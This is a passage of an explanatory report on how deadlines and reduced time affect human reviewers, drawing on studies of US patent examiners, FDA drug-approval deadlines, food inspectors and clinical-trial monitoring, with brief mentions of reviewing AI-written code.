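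Employers may also treat careful checking as a delay. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a workplace trial in late 2024 in which a company showed some code reviewers AI-written fixes based on their comments. Reviews took 5.5% longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. To avoid this, the company collapsed the fixes on the reviewers' screens and left the code's authors to deal with them. Review times returned to normal, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers' extra checks had been catching bad fixes.

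Direct evidence on hurried review of AI-written code is scarce. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students and 14 professionals the same 75 minutes to compare AI-written fixes for four security flaws, so the study did not compare different time limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, bases its discussion of time pressure on the pathology experiment and acknowledges that the setting differs.

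### How far the results carry

The time limits in these experiments differ from most employers' targets. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a pile of specimens to finish, rather than a countdown on each one. They can hurry through the easy specimens and save time for a difficult one, so a countdown may exaggerate the harm of working faster. But short experiments may also understate the harm, because a participant who works fast for an hour doesn't get as tired as someone who does it for months, or learn which checks can be skipped without anyone noticing. Sokolovskaya, interviewed in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), called for a larger study across several hospitals, with ordinary workloads and faster reading over long periods.

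Participants also have little to gain or lose. The virtual-reality experiment offered prizes of up to $100 for finding objects, whereas a reviewer with a quota may risk a promotion by searching for too long. Participants looking for a gun or a knife know what to look for. A patent examiner with 20 hours, or a tester with several weeks to examine an AI model, also has to decide where to search, what would count as a problem and when to give up on an idea. A deadline could affect those decisions as much as the search itself, and experiments that give people five seconds per image can't measure that effect.

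## Patent examiners followed as their time per application shrank

As examiners rise from early to senior grades, the US patent office roughly halves the hours it allows them for each application, although the applications stay much the same. Frakes and Wasserman followed thousands of examiners as their time shrank.

### How the quota works

The office sets the hours per application for each technology, now between about 19 and 35, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). It adjusts these hours by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14.

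hours per application = hours for the technology / grade factor

In the schedule that Frakes and Wasserman studied, a GS-12 examiner had 31.6 hours for an application for an AI invention. A GS-7 examiner had 45.1 hours (31.6 / 0.7), and a GS-14 examiner had 23.4 (31.6 / 1.35). For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance fell from 19.7 hours at GS-7 to 10.2 at GS-14.

Examiners earn credit for these hours in units called counts, and each application is worth two. The first report to the applicant, or "first office action", earns 1.25 counts, and later steps earn at most 0.5 each, according to GAO. For a GS-14 examiner with the AI application, the first report would be worth 1.25 / 2 × 23.4 = 14.6 hours. If it takes 20 hours, the examiner has to make up the other 5.4 hours on another application or outside working hours.

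The office then divides the credited hours by the hours the examiner spent on applications, leaving out holidays, sick leave and training. In USPTO's own example, an examiner who earns 72.7 credited hours in 69 hours spent on applications scores 105%. The pass mark rose from 95% to 100% for fiscal year 2026.

The system makes granting a patent the quickest way to finish an application. An examiner who grants one gets the remaining counts at once, but one who rejects it must wait for at least some of them until the applicant gives up or files again. Later steps also earn little credit, regardless of the work involved. Examiners told GAO that some applicants exploit this by rewriting all their claims after the first report. One examiner gets four hours for a final rejection, too little time to examine a new set of claims.

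### What examiners did with less time

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that were filed in or after March 2001 and had a final outcome by July 2012. They obtained the grades and years of service of about 9,000 examiners through freedom of information requests. Their main analysis covers nearly 1.2 million of the applications.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, adjusting for the year of each decision. A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would be misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more willing to grant patents all along.

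Senior examiners also don't seem to receive better inventions. Supervisors hand out applications more or less at random within a unit of 8 to 15 examiners. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman reports that Righi and Simcoe later found that examiners specialise within these units, but found little evidence that assignments depend on how much an application deserves a patent. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two things that an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe and Japan. Neither changed much with the examiner's grade from GS-11 upwards.

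Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. The table shows the hours per AI patent application and the rises in grant rate, in percentage points, averaged over all technologies.

| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
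| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign first reports | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, can sign everything | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The overall grant rate was 68%, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. The exact size within that range is uncertain. Wasserman told the Senate that an update with five more years of data gave 19 points even after adjusting for length of service. The direction is much clearer, since the grant rate rose with promotion in all 37 technology groups, although in a few, such as drugs, it dipped after the first promotion.

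In the adjusted figures, each lost hour was associated with a larger rise when examiners already had less time. Losing the first 10 hours on an AI application was associated with a rise of 3.3 points, and losing the next 11.7 hours with a further 7 points. The difference is much smaller in the unadjusted figures. The adjusted pattern is roughly what the search model predicts, and it supports the office's view that extra time brings diminishing returns. But GS-14 examiners, who had the least time, decided about a third of the applications.

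Examiners also changed what they looked for. Obviousness rejections, which take the longest, made up 45% of all rejections on average, but their share fell by about 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections on other grounds, such as a lack of novelty or an unclear description, levelled off but didn't fall.

Frakes and Wasserman estimated how hard examiners searched from the share of earlier documents listed on each patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. This share averaged 55%, and it fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 after adjusting for service. They call this measure crude. It covers only granted patents, and examiners who grant more applications have a different mix of patents.

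### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents because they correct false alarms raised by junior ones. They took 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. If senior examiners were simply correcting false alarms, their extra patents should have done well abroad. Instead, the share of patents that succeeded at both foreign offices, which averaged 44%, fell by 7 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14.

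That is a large fall, given that the extra patents were a small part of the total. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications at GS-7, and half of those patents succeed abroad. At GS-14 the examiner grants 71, and 43% of them, or about 30.5, succeed, so the 11 extra patents add less than one success. With the larger, unadjusted rise in grants, from about 54 to 72, the 18 extra patents would add about 4 successes.

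These numbers only roughly match the study's averages. The calculation also assumes that patents with foreign counterparts resemble the others, and that the examiner would have granted the original 60 at either grade. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 points, but even a 3-point fall would mean the extra patents did clearly worse than the rest.

A patent that fails abroad may still be valid in America. More than half of the American patents in the sample failed in Europe, Japan or both, and applicants may drop a foreign application just to save money. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the extra patents were more questionable than the typical one, but they can't say how many were granted by mistake.

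Examiners who run out of time have to grant the patent by default. Frakes and Wasserman note in their 2024 paper that the office tells examiners to do this because no search can prove that an earlier version of the invention doesn't exist, so the job could otherwise go on forever.

This default can encourage applicants to be unclear. In the model in *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2024), applicants can make their ideas harder to judge, and they do so more when examiners are lenient. Giving examiners more resources doesn't prevent this and may make it worse. If real applicants behave this way, examiners would spend some of any extra time untangling more confusing applications.

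*Why weak patents* (2017), by Lei and Wright, suggests that examiners recognise many of the weak patents they grant. Lei and Wright used text-analysis software to estimate which earlier patents an examiner could have cited, and from this how hard the examiner had searched. Examiners tended to search harder on weaker patents.

But examiners can't reject an application on suspicion alone, and they need time to put together the documents and argument. Lei and Wright's finding is about how examiners divide their hours between applications, and doesn't show what they would do with more. It suggests that some weak patents get through because the rules favour applicants, and extra time might not stop those.

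### What else changes with a promotion

Examiners who reach a higher grade have more experience, higher pay and eventually less supervision. Any of these could affect how many patents they grant.

Experience is hard to separate from office-wide changes over time because an examiner gains one year of service every calendar year. Frakes and Wasserman therefore grouped service into two-year bands. With grade held constant, grant rates rose by about 7 points after the first two years, stayed there for a few years and then gradually returned to their original level. Experience therefore explains part of the unadjusted rise, but the adjusted figures in the table already account for it.

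Examiners who stayed at one grade for long enough began to grant fewer patents, and their grant rate jumped again at the next promotion. Those who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate over 5 points lower than when they reached that grade. This is the best evidence against experience as the main cause, because the rate should have kept rising if long service simply made people lax. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners slowly learn to write better rejections in the time they have, until a promotion cuts that time.

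The results for the lowest grades are less reliable. Only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so there is little evidence of what they do there without a promotion. But the rise doesn't depend on those grades. When Frakes and Wasserman followed one group of examiners from GS-11 to GS-14, the grant rate rose by 9.7 percentage points, without the adjustment for length of service.

Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation, because examiners may take less care when nobody checks their work, however many hours they have. Examiners up to GS-13 need a colleague's approval for their decisions until they gain authority to sign first reports and, later, everything. But in the adjusted figures, 6.6 of the 10.3 points came before examiners had any signing authority.

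Supervisors could still have informally relaxed their scrutiny as they came to trust an examiner. Frakes and Wasserman doubt this, partly because obviousness rejections, which are the most sensitive to time, fell most. That isn't very convincing, since an examiner who was slacking would probably also skip the most laborious work. The falls in grant rates between promotions are better evidence, because supervisors would have had to relax at each promotion and then gradually become stricter again to produce them.

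A further doubt concerns examiners at grade GS-15, whom Frakes and Wasserman left out of the main analysis because the office's records of their hours conflict. The published schedule gives them about 70% of a GS-12 examiner's hours, but their individual records mostly show as many hours as at GS-12 or GS-13. When Frakes and Wasserman included them and assumed that the published schedule was right, they found the same pattern. If that means grants rose again at GS-15, and if the individual records are correct, then grants rose after a promotion that gave examiners more time, and something other than time would have to explain the rise. GS-15 examiners handled only about 3% of applications, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

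The official hours may also differ from the hours examiners work. Examiners in all six of GAO's focus groups described working unpaid or during paid leave to meet their quotas. If senior examiners do this more than junior ones, their actual time per application falls by less than half, and each hour they lose has a larger effect than an estimate based on official hours would show.

Finally, a promotion makes the whole quota harder to meet. A senior examiner has less time to search and more reason to want the quick credit that comes with a grant. The study can't separate these two effects, but an organisation deciding whether to raise a quota doesn't need to, because its reviewers would face both.

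### Rushing before the deadline

The weak rejections that examiners issued in the rush at the end of each quota period also caused delays. An examiner may have to follow a weak rejection with a second report that gives new grounds, and the second report earns no counts. In their 2016 paper, Frakes and Wasserman found that applications with a first report on the last day of the period spent almost 50 days longer at the office. They estimated that these delays caused up to 17% of the growth in the backlog.

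Frakes and Wasserman blame procrastination for the last-day rush, which they found grew as soon as examiners began working from home. They later acknowledged that some examiners may also have been leaving the hardest decisions until last. The office eventually granted patents on rushed and unrushed applications at nearly equal rates.

Rushing therefore mainly caused delay, whereas promotion, which cuts the time for every round, changed which applications became patents.

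### What it would cost to give examiners more time

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), Lemley argued that stricter examination isn't worth the money because most patents sit unused and few are licensed or taken to court. He considered it cheaper to save careful scrutiny for the few that turn out to matter.

Wasserman and Frakes (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. They estimated that doubling examiners' hours would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, which would mean about 80,000 fewer patents a year. Doubling the hours would cost $660 million a year and save $904 million, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*. Of the savings, $491 million would come from federal lawsuits, $112 million from disputes before the patent office's tribunal, and $301 million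 from the cost of getting applications through the office.

The dispute savings total only $603 million, which is less than the cost, so the case for doubling examiners' time depends on the estimated $301 million saved through fewer rounds of review. Wasserman calculated for the Senate that saving an estimated 0.56 rounds per application, at $2,500 a round and 430,000 applications a year, would be worth $602 million. Wasserman and Frakes halved that figure because they had doubts about the method. But their total leaves out harm that invalid patents do without reaching court, such as keeping prices high or discouraging competitors.

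Doubling would also take junior examiners well outside the range anyone has studied, since a GS-7 examiner would have about 90 hours for an AI application. In their 2017 study, Frakes and Wasserman considered the smaller step of giving everyone the hours of a GS-7 examiner. They estimated that this would cost about $130 million a year in salaries and save at least $161 million in litigation. They also used the unadjusted figures to predict that the grant rate would fall by 14 points. The same calculation with the adjusted figures gives about 7 points.

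Some patent lawyers dispute that the office grants too many bad patents. Gene Quinn, a patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, argues that nobody should expect perfection from an examination that costs an applicant $10,000 to $20,000. Challengers may spend more than $1 million to invalidate a patent, and an examiner with twice the time still might not find what they find. Another objection raised on IPWatchdog is that whether a patent is "bad" depends on whose standard is used, since Supreme Court decisions have changed what can be patented.

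These are good reasons to doubt the projected savings, because extra hours may not prevent the most expensive disputes, but they are much weaker objections to the finding about examiners. Whatever the right standard is, the same examiner granted more patents after a promotion, from a nearly random draw of applications. Quinn doesn't object to giving examiners more time, only to basing policy on this research.

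Matcham also views the office more favourably in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*. In Matcham's model of the application process, examiners screen fairly effectively, largely because they are well motivated. This finding is compatible with the effect of promotion, since a motivated examiner can still run out of time.

### More time from 2019

If cutting examiners' time leads to more bad patents, adding time should reduce them. A 2019 review of examination time led the office to give examiners about 9% more time per application on average, slightly less than they typically lose when promoted. The office later reported that reports and decisions that broke the legal requirements fell 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023.

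GAO doesn't accept this as proof that the extra time worked. The office never set a quality goal for the increase or rigorously evaluated its effect. The numbers are also counts rather than rates, so they could fall because the office checked fewer decisions. They start in fiscal 2020, after the review, so there is no clear baseline. In fiscal 2021 the office also began giving quality the same weight as output in examiners' appraisals, and it has added AI tools to its search system. GAO also found flaws in the office's quality scores. In surveys from 2021 to 2023, examiners still said they didn't have enough time.

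A better test should be possible, because some applications gained more time than others. Researchers could check whether grant rates fell more, and success abroad rose more, in the fields that gained the most time. They would need a lot of data. Judging by the effect of a single promotion, 9% more time would lower the grant rate by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a court ruling or a change in the mix of applications could easily hide a difference that small.

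## Drug reviewers and food inspectors close to a deadline

Drug reviewers and food inspectors work mainly to find dangers to people's health. When they miss one, people can fall ill or die, whereas a wrongly granted patent mostly costs money. Several researchers have compared these reviewers' decisions close to a deadline with their decisions at other times.

### The review clock for new drugs

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limit for deciding on a new drug, and patients and companies complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year made drug companies pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more staff. In return, the agency committed to deciding on nine in ten applications within six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within 12 months for the rest. After 1997, the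 12-month limit fell to 10 months. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

No law forces the FDA to meet the deadline for any particular drug, but missing too many deadlines could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug is late, approving it soon afterwards no longer improves the share of reviews the agency finishes on time.

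The default is the opposite of the patent office's, because a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Reviewers can also meet the deadline by rejecting an application or returning it to the company. One might therefore expect hurried drug reviewers to err towards caution.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers published a corrected analysis. Schick and colleagues also cast doubt on the result in a 2017 paper.

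A later, larger study led by Carpenter, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first tested whether the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the law, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as before the law. It was about twice as likely in the fourth month and about 1.5 times as likely in the eighth. (The paper describes these figures as comparisons between months, but its figures for before and after the law are exact reciprocals, so they must compare the same month under the two systems.) For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth once it was 10. It is hard to see what except the deadline could have moved the peak.

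They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, in a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Event after approval | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | Plausible range |
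| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning (the most serious kind on a label) | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, for any reason | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also drew about 70% more safety alerts. If 1% of the other drugs were withdrawn, odds 6.9 times as high would mean about 6.5% of these drugs were withdrawn. The ranges are wide because the FDA and drug companies rarely withdraw drugs, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

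The pattern held when Carpenter and colleagues tried other time windows, matched drugs with similar characteristics, and compared the drugs with others approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline. But the same researcher led both studies, and they must share many of the same drugs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

Rushed labels are one possible explanation. Reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described rushing to finish labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted an advisory committee less often on drugs with a deadline than on earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely than others to go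 to a committee, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If labels are the problem, some of the later warnings concern dangers that reviewers had found, or could have found, but didn't get onto the label in time. Giving reviewers more time to search the trial data wouldn't fix that if they still had to rush the label.

### December, month-ends and holidays

Reviewers also seem to hurry before dates that are not official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice an even monthly share. American regulators approved about 45% more drugs in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

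Approvals in the United States also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and those in the three Asian countries rose before Lunar New Year. Neither rise appeared in places that don't celebrate the holiday. Japan, one of the three Asian countries, moved its New Year to January 1 in 1873, so China and South Korea presumably account for the Lunar New Year rise. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so an annual budget target wouldn't explain a December surge. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

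Patients, doctors and companies report side effects to American and European regulators. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more of these reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, December drugs had about 10% more reports on top of that.

The true American figure for December could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 50%. That range may be too narrow, because a drug that treats several diseases appears several times in the data, and the standard errors account only for similarities between drugs for the same disease. For month-end approvals, the increase was about 24% in the United States and 8% in Europe.

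Popular drugs get more adverse event reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this in the American data and still found more reports for drugs approved in December. They also found that December drugs were no more novel than others and hadn't spent longer under review, so regulators don't appear to save difficult cases for the end of the year.

Companies might also time their submissions so that risky drugs come up for a hurried December decision. To test this, Cohen and colleagues calculated when each American drug was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had, if anything, slightly fewer reports than others.

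That makes strategic timing by companies unlikely, but it also weakens the rushing explanation. If hurried December reviews make drugs more dangerous, drugs due in December should show at least some of the harm, unless the due date barely predicts when the FDA decides. Alternatively, regulators may choose which drugs to finish in December, and the ones they choose may be riskier in some way the researchers couldn't measure.

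If regulators do rush, public pressure may explain why they approve more drugs instead of rejecting more. Cohen and colleagues point out that agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, while nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents. Companies and patients also protest against a rejection at once, but side effects may take years to become known. So holding an item by default may give little protection if outsiders measure the agency's output by its approvals.

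### Later harm and earlier misses

Approval dates were not random in either drug study. Reviewers may finish straightforward drugs early and spend the last weeks on drugs they have doubts about. Those drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. But the bias could also go the other way. If the hardest cases run past the deadline, the drugs approved just before it are relatively easy, and the comparison understates the harm from haste. Adjusting for the disease and priority status only partly corrects for these biases, because the data don't include the reviewers' own doubts.

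Researchers could largely avoid this problem by comparing drugs by due date, regardless of when the FDA decided. For example, they could compare drugs due when a review team had many other deadlines with drugs due when it had few. Reviewers can choose which drug to finish first, but they have much less influence over when companies apply.

A later warning also doesn't always mean that reviewers missed something. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one in 10,000 patients and 3,000 people took it in trials. There is about a 26% chance that at least one of them had liver failure, and a single case could easily be blamed on something else. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure, and the FDA will probably add a warning. More review time would not have found the problem in the trial data. Such cases would make later warnings a poor measure of reviewers' recall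 for any one drug, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why drugs approved near a deadline get more warnings.

Regulators may also knowingly approve a risky drug because patients have no good alternative. Conversely, some risks that reviewers miss never lead to a warning. If a drug slightly raises the rate of a common illness such as heart disease, doctors may not suspect the drug or report the cases.

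### What faster approval gained

Even if deadlines lead reviewers to miss some unsafe drugs, patients may still be better off. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at about 56,000 years. They intended this as an extreme upper limit, since they blamed the law for every safety withdrawal after it began and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. On these figures, the law saved at least three years of life for every year lost.

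The upper limit may be too low, because these estimates rely on voluntary reports and most side effects go unreported. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Graham and colleagues studied Californian patients and estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44% of the victims died, as the study assumed, and each lost about 16 years, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost years of life. That is about twice the highest estimate of what the law gained, so one widely used drug could reverse the balance. However, an FDA official dismissed the death toll as the product of a model based on assumptions, and it is unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

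The deadlines explain only part of the gain. The law also paid for more reviewers, so an organisation that copied the deadlines without the money shouldn't expect the same result.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated the number of deaths linked to December approvals alone. Each December, about 77 drugs win approval in the United States or Europe, and a typical drug draws about 1,200 reports. A 20% increase is about 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions gave up to 9,000. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, and the estimate leaves out patients who benefited from earlier approval. They acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, looser review could do more good than harm. But there would then be no reason to loosen it only in December. They suggest limiting how many drugs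 an agency can approve in one month, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved in the December rush.

In June 2025 the FDA went much further on speed when it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises selected companies a decision within one to two months. Companies submit part of the application beforehand, so the time for review shrinks by less than it appears to. Drugs approved this way haven't been on sale long enough for withdrawals and new warnings to show whether reviewers are missing more. If the FDA published how long reviewers spent on each part of these applications, outsiders could at least see which checks had become shorter.

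### Food inspectors near the end of a shift

Food inspectors visit the same kitchens repeatedly, so researchers can compare what an inspector finds at one place on different visits. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 visits by 86 inspectors to restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. On average, a visit lasted about an hour and the inspector cited 2.4 violations.

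Inspectors cited 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They cited 5.0% fewer, or about 12 fewer per 100 visits, when a visit risked running past the time they usually finished work. This drop grew with the likely overrun, reaching about 10% when a visit risked running more than an hour and a half late.

Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same business, so the effect couldn't come from inspectors visiting consistently cleaner places later in the day. They also adjusted for the month and year, the type of inspection, how many times the business had been inspected, and whether the visit fell at lunchtime. Inspectors also have limited freedom to arrange their visits. Health departments tell them to go by due date and group nearby businesses together, according to an earlier version of the research, *Assessing the Quality of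 Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017). Inspectors need evidence to cite a violation, so a fall in citations is more likely to mean more missed violations than fewer false alarms.

Visits that risked running late were 4.3% shorter, a difference of less than three minutes. Inspectors still cited violations at about the same rate per hour, so they seem to have missed more because they left sooner, not because they were tired. As the day went on, however, visits became shorter and inspectors also cited fewer violations per hour, which looks more like fatigue. A later finishing time might reduce what inspectors miss by leaving sooner, but not what they miss through fatigue.

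The number of violations inspectors found fell roughly in proportion to the time they lost. This fits a systematic search better than a random one. An inspector working through a checklist probably can't assume the last few items are unimportant.

Ibanez and Toffel also separated critical violations, which contribute more directly to food poisoning, from the rest. When a visit risked running late, inspectors cited 6.3% fewer non-critical violations. There was no clear effect on critical violations: the estimate was a fall of 2.6%, but the data are compatible with one of nearly 9%. The difference between the two kinds could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that hurried inspectors protect the most important checks.

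Inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations at a business for each extra violation at the previous business they inspected. Finding problems seems to make inspectors look harder, much as people in laboratory searches miss targets more often when targets are rare.

The measure of running late may be flawed. Ibanez and Toffel predicted the length of each visit from the length of the previous one at the same business, and long visits tend to have many violations. A business that has just had an unusually bad inspection will probably do better next time, because its owner fixes things or because the bad result was partly due to chance. Inspectors may therefore have found slightly cleaner kitchens on visits that looked likely to run late, even compared with the same kitchens at other times. This could account for some of the 5%, but it wouldn't explain why inspectors found fewer violations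 with each hour they had already worked, since that measure doesn't depend on the business's previous visit.

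## Randomised comparisons of lighter and heavier monitoring of clinical trials

Drug approvals and food inspections don't fall close to a deadline at random, which makes the effect of haste hard to isolate. Researchers studying clinical trial monitoring have randomly assigned hospitals to heavier or lighter checking. In the largest such study, halving the monitors' visits made little overall difference to the number of remaining problems that independent auditors counted, though some serious problems got through more often.

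### What monitors do and how much of it

A trial's sponsor is the company or institute that runs it, and its sites are the hospitals and clinics that monitors visit. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) describes visits in three British cancer trials. Monitors usually read consent forms, looked over the pharmacy and the site's files, and checked the trial records of about four patients against their medical notes. This last check is called source data verification. If the database gives a patient's blood pressure as 120 and the hospital's notes give 150, the monitor asks the site to correct the database entry.

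Monitors traditionally tried to verify every data point for every patient. Klatte, who led a 2021 review of monitoring methods, cites an estimate that this verification can use up to a quarter of a trial's budget. The alternative is risk-based monitoring, in which the sponsor decides beforehand which errors would most endanger patients or the results, and concentrates the checks on those.

Besides budgeting visits and time on site, sponsors can track the share of patients or data points that monitors verify. *Efficiency of eSource Direct Data Capture in Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials in Oncology* reports a finer measure, the number of minutes monitors spent on site for each patient appointment. Sponsors publish little about the amounts they require. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* reports that, of 386 published trial plans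 that mentioned monitoring, only 8% fully described what monitors would check, how often and who would do it.

Evidence on workloads is also limited. Monitors in one survey, *Investigation on the occupational situation of clinical research associates in China*, handled an average of 4.5 projects at about six hospitals and spent about eight days a month visiting them. More than 80% worked longer than standard hours, and more than a fifth worked over ten hours a day. Long hours could make monitors miss problems, but these figures can't show whether they do.

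### The ADAMON trial

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Their study, ADAMON (short for "adapted monitoring"), excluded high-risk trials, for which the risk-adapted plan required almost as much monitoring as the extensive one.

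At the extensively monitored sites, monitors verified all the data for all patients. At the other sites, they still checked consent forms, but they verified other key data for as few as 20% of patients, or at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems. In medium-risk trials they also verified everything for one patient per site, to catch errors that might affect every patient. Most low-risk sites got one visit. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

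Auditors who didn't know which sites had which kind of monitoring then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events, such as a death or an emergency hospital stay. They ignored violations the site had already corrected, so the audit counted only problems that monitoring had failed to find or fix.

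The auditors found at least one major problem in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. But the two groups had different mixes of patients from the 11 trials, and the difference almost disappeared when Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial. The overall percentages therefore don't show that lighter monitoring worked better.

The researchers had decided in advance how large an increase in major problems they would tolerate, known as the non-inferiority margin. They set it at 0.60 on the log-odds scale, where a share *p* of patients with a major problem becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The estimated effect of lighter monitoring was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The upper end of the interval was below the margin, so lighter monitoring met the test for non-inferiority. The table converts these numbers into shares of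 patients with a major problem.

| Effect of lighter monitoring | If extensive monitoring leaves problems in 7% of patients | If it leaves problems in 64% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best estimate (−0.04) | 7% | 63% |
| Worst case within the interval (+0.33) | 9% | 71% |
| Margin (+0.60) | 12% | 77% |

Brosteanu and colleagues had planned for a rate close to the one in the first column. At the rate the auditors found, the margin would have allowed a rise from 64% to 77%, which is hard to call tolerable. The interval is more reassuring because it rules out a rise to much more than 71%, but it still allows for a moderate loss.

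The outcome was also rather insensitive, because it recorded only whether a patient had any major problem. Patients with at least one had 2.5 on average, and a monitor who got two fixed would not have improved the score if a third remained. In one trial, auditors found a problem in 67 of 68 patients, so neither kind of monitoring could look better than the other. Sites also knew that auditors would come, which may have made staff more careful in both groups.

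### What heavier monitoring caught

Monitors recorded problems in 62% of patients at the extensively monitored sites, but in only 33% at the others, where they checked fewer patients. Finding these extra problems barely reduced the number left at the end, partly because many were impossible to undo, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or skipping a blood test before chemotherapy. Sites didn't seem to learn much either, as patients who joined later did not consistently have fewer problems. In some trials, the response to monitors' reports was too weak to deal with systematic problems.

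Consent forms are easier to correct, and for these Brosteanu and colleagues could match monitors' findings with auditors' findings. Monitors had flagged 432 of the 508 cases in which either group found a problem. That is a recall of about 85%, or less if both groups missed some problems. By the time of the audit, 69% of the problems that monitors had flagged were no longer present.

The most worrying result is that sites left more serious adverse events unreported under the lighter, risk-adapted monitoring. Auditors found 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, sites had never reported 23 of 128 (18%), or about 30 per 1,000 audited patients. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they had never reported 50 of 162 (31%), or about 58 per 1,000.

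ADAMON's main result doesn't show this difference because it counts both late and missing reports as major problems, even though only a late report can still alert the sponsor to a dangerous drug. The raw counts aren't adjusted for differences between trials and sites, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But full verification would plausibly help, since a monitor who reads all of a patient's medical notes is more likely to find a hospital stay that the site never reported.

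### OPTIMON and the Cochrane review

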